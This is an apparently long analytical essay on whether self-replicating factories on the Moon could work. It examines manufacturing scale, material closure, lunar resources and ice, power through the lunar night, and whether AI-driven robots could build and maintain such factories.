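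An interstellar probe that can't make all its own parts will eventually have to stop copying itself. If it carried 100 tonnes of the parts it couldn't make, and each copy used four tonnes, it could make 25 copies. Marinko uses the same reasoning against a reader who proposed a factory that grows by 1% a day. If the factory can make only 99% of itself, it stops when the imported stock runs out. A lunar factory could restock and keep growing, but its freight costs would grow with the industry.

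The fourth problem, ageing during a voyage of tens of thousands of years, doesn't apply to a trip to the Moon, which takes a few days. Nor does Marinko's later point that a probe has to carry its complete specification with it, because engineers could radio new blueprints to the Moon in seconds.

### Why a small plant isn't a cheap plant

Even if a seed contained every process it needed, each would have to work at a very small scale. A plant's minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which it gets close to the lowest cost its technology allows, and in much of heavy industry that size is very large.

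Ammonia, the raw material of most nitrogen fertiliser, is a good example because people have built plants for it at nearly every size. The largest single production line makes 3,670 tonnes a day (Rouwenhorst 2022, *Production technology updates*). A plant with five times the capacity of another typically costs only three times as much. This is mostly because tanks and pipes cost roughly in proportion to their surface, while output depends on their volume, and five times the volume needs only 2.9 times the surface.

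By the same rule, a plant a thousandth of the size would cost about 1/110 as much, which is nine times as much per tonne of output. Shrinking the units that extract nitrogen from air raises the cost per tonne even more. Rouwenhorst reports that ten times the capacity costs three times as much, so a unit a thousandth of the size would cost 1/27 as much, or 37 times as much per tonne.

Small plants are often less efficient too. A reactor with a thousandth of the volume is a tenth as wide and has ten times as much surface per litre, so it loses heat much faster. PtX Hub lists heat loss and the energy used to compress gas among the main difficulties of miniature ammonia plants.

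The University of Minnesota opened a very small wind-powered ammonia plant in 2013. It cost $3.75 million and could make about 25 tonnes a year, according to Ammonia Industry's *Morris, MN — University of Minnesota*.

| Plant | Output (tonnes a year) | Cost per tonne of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Large new US plants | Over 200,000 | $900 to $2,000 |
| Two small commercial US plants | About 33,000 and 200,000 | $1,900 to $2,250 |
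| University of Minnesota pilot plant | 25 | $150,000 |

*The capital intensity of small-scale ammonia plants* (Brown, 2018) gives the costs of the commercial plants. The Minnesota plant cost at least 75 times as much per tonne as the large ones. It also used about 15.4 megawatt-hours of energy per tonne, compared with an industry average of about 12 and about 8 in the newest plants. Part of the gap has other causes, because the Minnesota plant was a one-off pilot that made its hydrogen from water instead of natural gas.

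The plant also fell short of its target. In *Performance of a Small-Scale Haber Process*, Reese, Marquart and colleagues analysed five runs lasting 4 to 43 days. The reactor reached about 565 kelvin instead of the intended 670, and the plant made ammonia at a rate of about 13 tonnes a year, roughly half its stated capacity. They thought a hotter reactor would fix most of the shortfall. During start-up the team also faced leaks throughout the plant, materials that ammonia damaged and controls that were hard to program. The equipment came from eleven companies, one of them in Italy, so even this small plant depended on a large industry.

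Small size is therefore a disadvantage, but it doesn't rule a plant out. Both small commercial plants in the table made sense to their owners because they had buyers nearby, and a lunar plant would only have to beat the price of shipping from Earth. Some equipment also works well at small scale because it is modular, including solar panels and electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

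But small size slows a self-replicating factory's growth as well as raising its costs, because the factory has to build all the extra equipment itself. If every plant in the invented economy that grew by 50% a year needed nine times as much machinery for the same output, growth would fall to 0.6/9 − 0.1, or about minus 3% a year. That is a worst case, since not every process scales down as badly as a chemical plant. The penalty also shrinks as the industry grows, so it slows the first few doublings most.

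Steelmakers have partly overcome the need for large plants. Tarr (1977), in *The Minimum Optimal Scale Steel Plant in the Mid-1970's*, estimated that a plant with blast furnaces had to make about 6 million tons a year to get the full cost savings of size, while one with electric furnaces needed only 0.5 to 3 million. The figures are old, but they show that a different process can cut the minimum efficient size severalfold. However, the small steelworks known as minimills start by melting scrap, as *The Rise of Minimill Steel Producers in Italy and Spain* explains. They therefore rely on mining and smelting that others have already done, and the Moon has no scrap apart from old spacecraft.

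### Tracing a ball bearing

Ball bearings let wheels, motors and machine tools turn smoothly. The table shows why a small factory would struggle to make them. Most of the steps come from GlobalSpec's *How ball bearings are manufactured*.

| Stage | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Steel | Iron with about 1% carbon and 1.5% chromium, melted and then cleaned of oxygen |
| Rings | Steel tube, lathes and cutting tools |
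| Balls | Steel wire, a press with hollow dies, and hard plates that roll off the seam |
| Hardening | A furnace at about 850 °C, a bath of hot oil, then two hours at about 170 °C |
| Finishing | Separate grinding of the faces, bore and ball track, then polishing with fine abrasives |
| Cage to space the balls | Stamped steel or brass, or moulded nylon |
| Assembly | Gauges to match each set of balls to its rings, and usually grease |

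Each entry has its own supply chain. The cutting tools and dies must be harder than the steel, the grinding wheels and polishing compounds wear away, and the oil and grease come from the petrochemical industry. The spindles of the grinding machines also run on bearings.

Bearing steel is harder to make than its short recipe suggests. SKF, the Swedish bearing maker, describes hard specks of oxide as the most dangerous flaws in the steel, because cracks start there. Steelworks remove them by stirring the melt with magnetic fields and bubbling argon through it under vacuum. Industrial plants routinely get oxygen down to six parts per million, and Bhadeshia (2012) notes that the usual equipment for experimental batches can't match that. One Chinese steelworks made a few tons of bearing steel in 1970, with more than 15 parts per million of oxygen, and now makes it on a scale of 700,000 tonnes,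 according to *Steelmaking Technologies and With Focus on Micro Inclusion Development* (2014).

The Moon's natural vacuum, which is better than any steelworks can produce, would help with one of these steps. But the Moon has no convenient source of argon, and its soil is made almost entirely of the oxides that steelmakers work hard to keep out of steel.

### Can wear outrun replication?

Marinko makes his case entirely in thermodynamic terms. Each new copy has to rebuild the entire production chain, from unconcentrated rock to precision parts, and every step uses up exergy, the energy that can do useful work, while the existing machines keep wearing out. He accepts that physics allows self-replication but asks whether a site can supply enough exergy to complete the chain before the losses overtake it.

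Energy itself is unlikely to be the limit on the Moon. Marinko says he won't rest his argument on power needs, because sunlight is abundant and having plenty of heat doesn't make steel clean. To grow, the industry must still build machines faster than they wear out, and Metzger's model gives a way to compare the two rates. In that model the first set of machines takes 3.9 years to print its successor with slow printers and nine months with fast ones. If crude machines made from lunar alloy lasted three years on average, the industry would shrink with slow printers but have plenty of time to grow with fast ones.

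Fast production can therefore make up for a lot of wear. The worst combination is slow production and short-lived parts, and crude manufacturing makes that combination more likely. NSK, another bearing maker, says that steel containing more oxygen fatigues sooner. A factory that accepted dirtier steel to simplify its processes would have to replace its bearings more often. Nobody has made a machine from lunar metal, so nobody knows how long one would last.

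A long chain also loses more time to breakdowns. Suppose a factory had 50 steps in a row, with one machine for each and no stockpiles in between. If each machine worked 98% of the time and they failed independently, the whole line would run only 36% of the time. A spare for each machine would raise that to 98%, but the factory would weigh twice as much. Tarr reports that a blast furnace had to close for two months every three or four years to have its lining replaced, so an efficient steel plant needed at least two. By stockpiling steel and working the other furnace harder, the plant could keep its rolling mills running at about 80% during the repair.

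Probably the best answer to Marinko, raised by two readers, Henry Cordova and Elisee Reclus, is that living things have copied themselves all over the Earth without anyone designing them. Marinko replied that cells manage this by tolerating errors and losing most of their offspring, in warm water that carries materials to them. In his words, "self-replication is cheap if you can pay in error and time". A factory that must hit exact tolerances on a deadline can accept neither. His case is therefore much stronger against annual doubling than against a lunar industry that grows over generations.

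### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders can answer that a lunar factory doesn't need ball bearings like the ones on Earth. Many shafts could turn in plain bearings, which are little more than smooth sleeves and need no balls, no cage and much less grinding. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) applies this approach to an entire machine, designing everything around a short list of lunar materials. Ellery (2022) takes the opposite view from Marinko, as the title *Self-replicating probes are imminent* shows.

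Ellery's group has demonstrated pieces of this, such as its printed motors. Defenders still assume that a complete set of simplified machines could make another set, and that the copies would last long enough to do the same. History offers some support, since people went from stone tools to steel and then to precision machinery. Marinko accepts this progression, but he notes that those people had rich ores, water, air and the knowledge of earlier societies, and that nobody has worked out what a machine would need for each step.

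Substitution can also fail. Lindsey described a colleague who spent years looking for a replacement for indium tin oxide, the transparent conductor in flat screens, without success. Lindsey also complained that almost nobody is doing the practical process research needed to settle space. Another reader thought this was exaggerated because the Space Studies Institute has funded such work for decades.

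For bulky parts, casting is an easier reply to defend. Foundries have long cast frames, housings and pipes, and rough castings would do for much of a factory's mass, though not for the track of a ball bearing. Marinko says steel shrinks by about 7% as it solidifies, so precise parts need further shaping, and casting does not remove oxide specks. Nobody has yet run a foundry on lunar metal.

The strongest reply is to import the light, difficult parts, especially bearings, which weigh so little. This requires no new manufacturing technology, only reliable cargo landings, which Starship hasn't yet achieved. Alex Tolley, another of Marinko's readers, proposed something similar for interstellar travel: a factory ship that carries the parts it can't make and builds simpler probes from local material. Marinko liked the idea but said it supported his main point, because the ship could build only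 until its stock ran out. A lunar industry that kept receiving imports could become large and useful, but its growth would stay tied to Earth's. It would probably depend on Earth longest for chips. Lindsey, who is otherwise more hopeful than Marinko, calls chip-making by far the biggest hurdle.

The final reply is that AI could do the redesign. With an enormous engineering effort, it might find a much smaller set of machines than human designers have, because factories on Earth developed around cheap shipping and specialised suppliers, and nobody had a reason to minimise the number of different processes. This is plausible but still an assumption, and there isn't yet a complete design on paper to improve. Marinko has started one, called Project Hephaistos, which will list every component that an imaginary probe can't make and every problem he has set aside.

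AI could greatly speed up that kind of accounting, but it would take longer to replace physical testing. The Minnesota plant used a century-old process that chemical engineers understand thoroughly, yet its leaks and unsuitable materials showed up only when the team switched it on. An AI could run many such tests at once in vacuum chambers on Earth, but to find out how long a furnace lining lasts, it would still have to run the furnace until the lining failed.

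## Can the Moon supply the materials and the power?

A factory that grows on the Moon has to make most of its mass from regolith. Geologists know what regolith contains from samples that astronauts brought home. The best-known kind comes from the maria, the Moon's dark volcanic plains. Seven elements make up more than 98% of mare regolith, according to averages from Freitas and Gilbreath.

| Element | Share of mare regolith by mass | What a factory could use it for |
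|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 41.3% | Rocket propellant, air |
| Silicon | 20.4% | Solar cells, glass |
| Iron | 13.2% | Frames, tools, motor cores |
| Calcium | 7.9% | Electrical wire that stays in vacuum |
| Aluminium | 6.8% | Frames, wiring, radiators |
| Magnesium | 5.8% | Light alloys |
| Titanium | 3.1% | Strong, heat-resistant parts |

The bright highlands, which include the south pole, have more aluminium and calcium and less iron than the dark maria. Everywhere on the Moon, the metals and silicon are chemically bound to oxygen. Freeing them takes a lot of energy but also yields oxygen.

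The solar cells and radiators that SpaceX wants to make on the Moon would use elements on this list, as Musk pointed out in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Elon Musk* (2026). If a plant recovered 93% of each element, as Freitas and Gilbreath assume, it would need about 5 kilograms of mare soil to produce a kilogram of silicon and about 16 to produce a kilogram of aluminium.

### What is scarce, and which parts need it

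According to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in the early 1970s that machines made of iron, aluminium and silicon would need no water and could sustain themselves on sunlight and rock. Real machines also need small amounts of many other materials. The table gives their concentrations in mare soil in parts per million (ppm). Most of the proposed substitutes come from Ellery (2021), *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*.

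| Scarce element | Concentration (ppm) | Parts that need it | Possible substitute or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 104 | Steel, plastic insulation, rubber seals, oils | Silicones, glass, ceramics |
| Nitrogen | 95 | Nylon, ammonia, air for crews | Gas baked out of the soil |
| Hydrogen | 55 | Water, plastics, rocket fuel | Polar ice |
| Copper | 14 | Motor windings, cables, circuit boards | Aluminium, nickel or calcium |
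| Fluorine and chlorine | 174 and 26 | Acids for refining metal, gases for etching chips | Recycling, salt from Earth |
| Nickel, cobalt and tungsten | 169, 40 and 0.4 | Magnets, cutting tools, vacuum tubes | Metal from buried meteorites |
| Neodymium | 38 | Strong permanent magnets | Aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets |
| Lithium | 13 | Batteries | Flywheels |

Copper ore on Earth averages about 0.5% copper, nearly 350 times the concentration in mare soil. Producing a tonne of copper on the Moon would mean processing about 70,000 tonnes of soil. Using a substitute would be much easier. A lunar factory could even use calcium wire, which corrodes quickly in Earth's air but not in a vacuum.

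Carbon is harder to avoid. Ellery puts the amount at about 206 grams per cubic metre of regolith. A tonne of bearing steel contains 10 kilograms of carbon, so it needs about 50 cubic metres of regolith, or 80 tonnes, which is manageable. A tonne of polyethylene, the plastic that insulates many cables, needs about 7,000 tonnes of regolith, and a tonne of the simplest silicone needs about 2,600. Ellery therefore plans to use silicone only where wiring has to bend, and glass or ceramic elsewhere.

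The easiest shortages to overlook are of the chemicals used to refine metal, since these don't end up in the finished machine. One of Ellery's routes to aluminium uses hot hydrochloric acid to break down the highland mineral anorthite. By his equations, each kilogram of aluminium takes about 5.3 kilograms of chlorine, which the plant has to recover and reuse. If 1% of the chlorine escaped on each pass, the plant would need 53 kilograms of new chlorine per tonne of aluminium. It could extract that from about 1,750 tonnes of soil. If it imported the chlorine instead, the imports would weigh 5.3% as much as the aluminium, and this leak alone would keep the plant below 95% closure.

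Ellery wants to import salt from Earth as a safeguard against uncontrolled replication, because a factory that depended on imported sodium and chlorine couldn't keep replicating if people stopped sending them. This is sensible, but it means that Ellery's design isn't meant to reach full closure.

### Ice at the poles

Hydrogen and carbon may be easier to get near the poles. In October 2009 NASA crashed an empty rocket stage into Cabeus, a shadowed crater near the south pole, and observed the debris cloud. It contained about 5.6% water by weight, give or take 2.9 percentage points, along with carbon monoxide, ammonia and methane, according to Air & Space's *How Much Water Is on the Moon?* A tonne of soil that wet would hold about 6 kilograms of hydrogen, over a hundred times as much as ordinary regolith.

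However, that result comes from one crater. Shuai Li's team at the University of Hawaiʻi has since searched more widely with ShadowCam, a NASA camera on a South Korean orbiter that photographs dark craters by the faint light reflected from their walls. The university's *A puzzling case* (2026) reports that the team found no widespread surface ice at concentrations above 20 to 30%. A few patches, 20 to 50 metres across, scattered light the way ice does and probably contain more than 10% ice. Scientific American concluded that there is probably "not much" water in the dark craters.

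The two findings are compatible because ShadowCam can't detect ice spread thinly through the soil. Li's team says that would take detectors sensitive to less than 1% ice. The team needed images from several angles to recognise ice, and had them for only six locations. Many of the patches lie near young craters, so there may be more ice just below the surface.

For a factory, the size of the ice patches matters as much as their concentration. A patch 50 metres across containing 10% ice would hold roughly 330 tonnes of water in its top metre. That would be very useful to a small base, but a million-tonne industry would need many such patches.

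Remote sensing from orbit can't directly verify the Moon's water ice or show where it came from, according to Li, Cao and Kan's *In-situ Detection and Quantitative Analysis Methods for Lunar Water Ice in PSRs* (2026). Their institute's water analyser is due to fly on a small hopping probe that China's Chang'e-7 mission will carry to the south pole. But on 23 August 2026, a day before the planned launch, China's space agency announced that the mission would miss its launch window for the year, Xinhua reported in *China's Chang'e-7 launch will not proceed in planned window this year* (2026).

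### How much of a factory the Moon could supply

The most commonly quoted closure figure, 90 to 96%, comes from studies around 1980 which found that lunar sources could provide that share of a space factory's mass. Freitas and Zachary point out that those studies looked at factories that make products, not factories that make more factories. A plant that makes solar power satellites can import its machine tools once and use them for decades, but a growing industry needs new machine tools each time it doubles.

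The 1980 NASA team therefore did its own accounting. They asked how many kilograms of soil a factory would have to process to get enough of each element for one kilogram of new factory. They called this the extraction ratio:

R = (share of the element in the factory) / (share in the soil × recovery)

Mare soil is 13.2% iron, so if a factory is half iron and 93% of the iron is recovered, each kilogram of factory takes 0.5/(0.132 × 0.93), or about 4 kilograms of soil. If the factory is also 2% copper, the copper takes about 1,500 kilograms of soil. The same soil can supply both metals, so the scarcest element determines how much the robots have to dig.

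The team tried three mixes of materials for the factory. One matched what the whole US economy used, and another matched a simpler average of what Americans consumed, excluding fuel. The third was the team's own estimate for the 100-tonne seed.

| Recipe | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure | Soil to copy a 100-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg | About 300,000 tonnes |
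| Average US consumption without fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg | About 163,000 tonnes |
| The seed's own design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |

All three recipes reached 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The last few per cent required so much digging that the team suggested making 90 to 95% locally and importing the rest. They also showed that designing with 18 elements instead of 84 cuts the digging by a factor of 66.

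But this accounting covers only elements. A factory with all the iron, carbon and chromium it needs may still be unable to make a ball bearing, and the team treated the supply of parts as a separate problem. They also ignored losses of chemicals like Ellery's chlorine and assumed 93% recovery for every element, which looks very optimistic for those present at only a few parts per million. So the 90% figure is best read as an upper limit on what a factory could make for itself at that rate of digging.

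The soil was also mare soil. The poles have the sunlight and the ice, but their soil has much less iron, so a polar factory would need to use more aluminium.

### What the last few per cent would cost

The imports a growing industry needs follow from a short formula:

imports per doubling = (1 − closure) × existing mass

An industry of 100,000 tonnes at 96% closure needs 4,000 tonnes from Earth for its next doubling and 8,000 tonnes for the one after.

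| Doubling | Industry grows from | Imports at 90% closure | At 96% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 4,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2nd | 200,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes | 8,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 5th | 1.6 million tonnes | 160,000 tonnes | 64,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 10th | 51 million tonnes | 5.1 million tonnes | 2 million | 512,000 | 51,200 |

By Metzger's ratio of four kilograms in orbit for each kilogram landed on the Moon, landing the first 4,000 tonnes would require launching about 16,000 tonnes, seven times what SpaceX launched in 2025.

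If rockets can land only a fixed tonnage each year, growth stops being exponential. At 96% closure, 4,000 tonnes of imports a year limit the industry to adding 100,000 tonnes a year. An industry that started at 100,000 tonnes would weigh 1.1 million tonnes after ten years, compared with 102 million if it doubled every year. To keep doubling on the same 4,000 tonnes, it would have to halve its imported share each time, from 4% to 2% to 1% and so on, reaching 99.992% closure by the tenth doubling.

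Spare parts add to this. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, an industry of 100,000 tonnes at 96% closure would need to import another 400 tonnes a year to maintain its size. The real figure could be higher, since bearings and electronics are among the parts most likely to fail.

Early on, though, the imports are small. Growing from 100 tonnes to 100,000 at 96% closure would take about 4,000 tonnes from Earth in total. This is why Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who founded the Space Studies Institute, thought full closure wasn't worth pursuing. In 1990 he recommended making only the heavy, repetitive parts off Earth and importing the complicated light ones. He expected that a seed of under 50 tons could process about 100,000 tons of lunar material a year after seven doublings.

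Seven doublings at 96% closure would need only about 250 tons of imports, so O'Neill's arithmetic was reasonable, but his schedule was too optimistic. He hoped for pilot plants by 2000, doubling times as short as two months, and full production between 2002 and 2005.

### Why chips would come from Earth longest

Chips are the best example of a part that is cheap to ship and very hard to make. A fifth of the Moon's soil is silicon, but solar cells need silicon that is about 99.999% pure, and chips need it thousands of times purer. Making chips also takes tiny amounts of many elements the Moon is short of, including boron and arsenic, as well as etching gases that contain fluorine.

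The chipmaking machines are harder still. Musk told Patel that China has been held back mainly because it can't copy the equipment of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuit patterns. If he is right, even an economy with China's resources hasn't yet closed this gap on Earth. He also said a new chip plant takes about five years to reach high-volume production, and admitted he doesn't yet know how to build one.

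Ellery proposes using vacuum tubes instead of chips, which need only nickel, tungsten, a few alloys and glass. The early computer ENIAC had about 17,000 tubes and filled a room. Ellery accepts that tubes can't reproduce a modern processor, so he proposes small analogue circuits that each do one job, such as steering a robot around obstacles. These could adjust the strength of their connections but not their layout, which would limit what they could learn.

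Such a robot might dig very well, but it couldn't run anything like the AI that Musk and Binder have in mind. A lunar industry that made all its own parts this way would still need imported chips, or controllers on Earth, to direct its robots. A factory therefore depends on chips more than their weight suggests.

### What engineers have made so far

Engineers divide in-situ resource utilisation into excavating the soil, concentrating the useful minerals, and extracting the elements. *Design and Development of a Modular Bucket Drum Excavator for Lunar ISRU* (2025) describes a digging tool for a Japanese research programme on AI-driven lunar robots. Ellery's group built a 32-kilogram prototype mining rover called Kapvik. Most of the money and attention has gone to extraction.

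The choice of extraction method depends on the site. At about 1,000 °C, hydrogen can remove oxygen from ilmenite, an iron-titanium mineral common in the maria, leaving iron behind. *Physicochemical properties of lunar regolith simulant for in situ oxygen production* (2026) explains that the poles and highlands have too little ilmenite for this to work well. Samples from the Apollo missions and China's Chang'e-5 also contain more complicated mixtures of minerals than a design based on pure ilmenite allows for. This has increased interest in methods that work with any regolith.

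The space company Blue Origin is developing one of these under the name Blue Alchemist. Vlada Stamenkovic, who leads the work, described the process to the journalist Paul Marks in early 2026. A reactor heats crushed regolith to 1,600 °C until it melts and conducts electricity, and electrodes pass a current through the melt. Oxygen collects at one electrode and bubbles off, while metal and silicon collect at the other. Raising the voltage releases iron first, then silicon, then aluminium, and the remaining material can be made into glass.

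This approach uses no acids, chlorine or water, so it avoids the reagent problem. However, the reactor and its electrodes have to survive a melt hotter than molten steel.

Blue Origin has made solar cells and wire from simulated regolith since 2021, according to SpaceWar. Ex Terra's *Blue Alchemist Process from Blue Origin Wins Tipping Point Partnership* reports that the process purifies silicon to more than 99.999%, which is enough for efficient solar cells. Blue Origin calculates that without glass covers, radiation would destroy the cells in a few tens of days.

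NASA has put $34.7 million into the project. In September 2025 the design passed its critical design review, which checks that a design is complete enough to build. Blue Origin planned to put the reactors and manufacturing robots into large vacuum chambers in 2026, feed in simulated regolith and produce finished solar cells without human help. Blue Origin also predicts in *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* that making oxygen on the Moon will eventually cut the cost of lunar landings by up to 60%.

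Other experiments have tested individual parts of a factory.

| Experiment | Material | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Origin's solar cells and wire | Simulated regolith, with a little Apollo soil for comparison | Laboratory, with vacuum tests planned for 2026 |
| Ellery's alumina | Simulated regolith | Laboratory |
| Ellery's printed electric motor | Commercial printing material and copper tape | Laboratory |
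| Ellery's aluminium tracks on silicone | Aluminium alloy melted by sunlight through a lens | Laboratory |
| Titanium test parts printed from electrolysed powder | Titanium oxide | Laboratory |

None of these took place on the Moon, and none used real lunar soil as its main material. NASA gives Blue Origin only a tiny amount of Apollo soil, which the team uses to check that its simulants are realistic. Stamenkovic is confident that the reactor can handle any regolith because scientists have studied the Apollo samples so thoroughly. That confidence is probably justified as far as the regolith's chemistry is concerned.

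Low gravity is a bigger unknown. Oxygen bubbles rise more slowly in weak gravity, so they could cling to an electrode and block the current. Blue Origin can't reproduce a sixth of Earth's gravity in a laboratory for long, so it has simulated the flow on computers, changing the shape of the reactor and electrodes until the design worked. Stamenkovic expects regolith to be "full of surprises".

Ellery's partly printed motor is still far from one that could be made on the Moon. The group printed the rotor and shaft and used a magnet printed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the windings were copper tape. A lunar version would need aluminium or nickel windings. Motors are so common in a self-replicating factory that Ellery treats every machine in it as an arrangement of them.

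Structures are a more modest goal. Sintering, which heats grains until they fuse without fully melting, could turn plain regolith into paving, walls and landing pads with no chemical processing. Ellery's group has a lens two metres across that can heat a spot to about 1,500 °C, and plans to send concentrated sunlight through optical fibres to a printer. Sintered parts could make up much of a base's mass, but they wouldn't help the base make motors.

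### Power through a two-week night

Sunlight on the Moon is plentiful during the day. Stamenkovic thinks a useful chemical plant needs about a megawatt, nearly seven times what the International Space Station's solar panels produce. At Shubov's figure of 22 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a one-megawatt plant running half the time would refine about 200 tonnes of aluminium a year. Freitas and Zachary estimated that their 100-tonne seed would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. A modest field of panels could therefore power a seed, as long as it could cope with the lack of sunlight at night.

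Over most of the Moon, the night lasts about 354 hours, so keeping a one-megawatt plant running throughout would take 354 megawatt-hours of storage. Ellery suggests flywheels, heavy wheels that store energy by spinning, because a factory could build them from lunar glass or steel and they don't need lithium. Glass ones might hold 100 watt-hours per kilogram and steel ones 30. The plant would need at least 3,500 tonnes of flywheels, 35 times the mass of the 1980 seed, so it could not start out with enough storage for a full night.

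A factory could stop each night, as the 1980 design does, but this would halve its output. It would also have to keep its electronics warm and restart its furnaces every month. In a molten-regolith reactor, the melt would freeze around the electrodes unless something kept it hot.

The polar ridges offer a way around this, but how well it works depends on the site. Metzger's model assumed that machines there could work 70% of the time. China's Chang'e-7 was to land near Shackleton crater at the south pole and run mainly on solar power. Its planners' preliminary estimate was only about 100 days a year of particularly good lighting, Chinese state television reported, according to David (2026), in *What Delayed China's Moon Mission?*.

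A factory could get more sunlight than a lander by putting panels on masts tall enough to rise above the shadows of nearby hills, and by connecting several ridges by cable. But if it could work only 100 days a year, Metzger's first generation of machines would take about two years to print its successor instead of nine months.

Polar sunlight is also harder to scale up. The Sun stays close to the horizon, so panels have to stand upright, and each row shades the one behind. A single ridge doesn't have room for enough panels to power an industry that keeps doubling. A large industry could instead run a loop of panels and cable around the pole, so that some panels were always in daylight. At 85 degrees latitude the loop would be about 950 kilometres long. The Moon has plenty of aluminium for the cable, but only a factory that had already grown large could build the loop.

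Nuclear reactors would work at any site. In 2025 NASA set a goal of having a 100-kilowatt reactor ready for the Moon by about 2030. Ten of these would supply Stamenkovic's megawatt. Early factories could import their reactors, but a growing factory would need more reactors and therefore more imports.

Ellery would have the factory build its own nuclear reactors, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* suggests modelling them on Britain's Magnox reactors. These are a sensible choice because they ran on unenriched uranium, and enrichment is difficult. However, average mare soil contains only 0.8 ppm of uranium, so extracting a tonne would take over a million tonnes of soil. The Magnox reactors also contained hundreds of tonnes of graphite, which is carbon, and each hundred tonnes would take about 800,000 tonnes of lunar soil. Some regions of the Moon are richer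 in uranium, and a different design could use less carbon, but building a reactor from local materials is a project for a large industry rather than a seed factory.

Building even a billion tonnes of satellites a year, the lowest figure Musk gave Patel for the mass driver, would take far more than this. If half of that mass were aluminium, refining it would take about 1.3 terawatts of continuous power, over a third of the world's electricity generation.

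### Factories in orbit

A factory in empty space, far enough from Earth, would have sunlight almost all the time, so it wouldn't need to store power for long nights. But its materials would have to come from Earth, the Moon or the asteroids.

Companies have so far made only very small products in orbit, using materials from Earth. A 3D printer from the company Made In Space produced plastic parts on the International Space Station in 2014. In 2024 a capsule from Varda Space Industries brought back crystals of an HIV drug grown in orbit. Unlike steel beams, drug crystals can be valuable enough to pay for the flight.

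O'Neill saw the Moon as the obvious source of materials. In a 1977 plan, a lunar base weighing under 1,000 tons and maintained by ten people would supply raw material to workshops in space. Workshops his institute held between 1978 and 1980 estimated that partly self-replicating factories of 15 to 107 tons could double every 90 days. Participants expected people on Earth to control much of the work by radio, but thought repairers would still have to be in space.

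Asteroids could supply what the Moon lacks. Some are rich in carbon, and others are mostly metallic nickel and iron. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1984 that robot factories on asteroids could grow exponentially as long as machines multiplied faster than they wore out. A NASA-sponsored workshop in 1980 imagined a "Hive" of intelligent machines in the asteroid belt that would build solar power satellites, telescopes and more Hives.

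The workshop's schedule was much slower than today's. The members expected the first Hive in 2040 and a replication time of five years, giving 1,000 new Hives by 2080. But doubling every five years from 2040 gives only 256 Hives by 2080, and the population wouldn't pass 1,000 until 2090.

An asteroid factory would also be hard to support from Earth, since spare parts might take months or years to arrive and people couldn't steer the robots from here. An asteroid seed would therefore have to arrive with much higher closure than a lunar one, and with robots that could look after themselves.

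## Can robots build and maintain factories without people?

Even in highly automated factories on Earth, people assemble new equipment and repair existing equipment. A growing lunar industry would need robots to do nearly all of this work. The argument that they could do it depends mostly on AI.

### The argument that AGI would bring capable robots

Binder argues that robots already have good enough hardware but lack good control. Since the late 1940s, people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than any human arm for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance.

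Binder thinks AGI would remove that limit, because an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs like mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, real-time control and a good sense of how objects move. The robots wouldn't need very dexterous hands either. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, a cable-operated prosthesis with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A factory designed for robots could also attach a drill directly to an arm.

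The remote-controlled arms are good evidence that a machine can do skilled work when a competent person controls it, but much weaker evidence that it can work cheaply, or for years without a technician. Binder notes that remote control was only worthwhile where a person couldn't be present. The Moon is such a place, so cost matters less there, but there is also no technician on site.

The strongest evidence for Binder's August 2026 essay arrived within weeks. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds the painting was remarkably good. The arm cost about $150, and Astra had no special training for robots, according to 机器之心's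 *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). In other tests Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 tries, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

The robotics company XDOF runs a harder test, in which a model controls a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% (量子位, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before. All 143 earlier attempts at the shirt had failed. This fits Binder's argument, since the success rate doubled with a new model and no improvement to the arm.

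Models like Astra are still too slow for reflexes. In one test, Astra steered a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, and managed only five seconds. For arm work, the model chooses where the hand should go and simpler software moves the joints. This split would suit the Moon quite well, because the slow planning could run in a data centre on Earth. The reflexes would run on the robot, since three seconds is too long to wait for a reply.

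### Why working robots spread slowly

The main argument against such factories arriving soon is that machines have taken a long time to spread even after they worked. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about the timing in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk.

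Cotra and Lee discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep growing their own population if every human died. This would be full closure, including control, with the whole Earth's resources available. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

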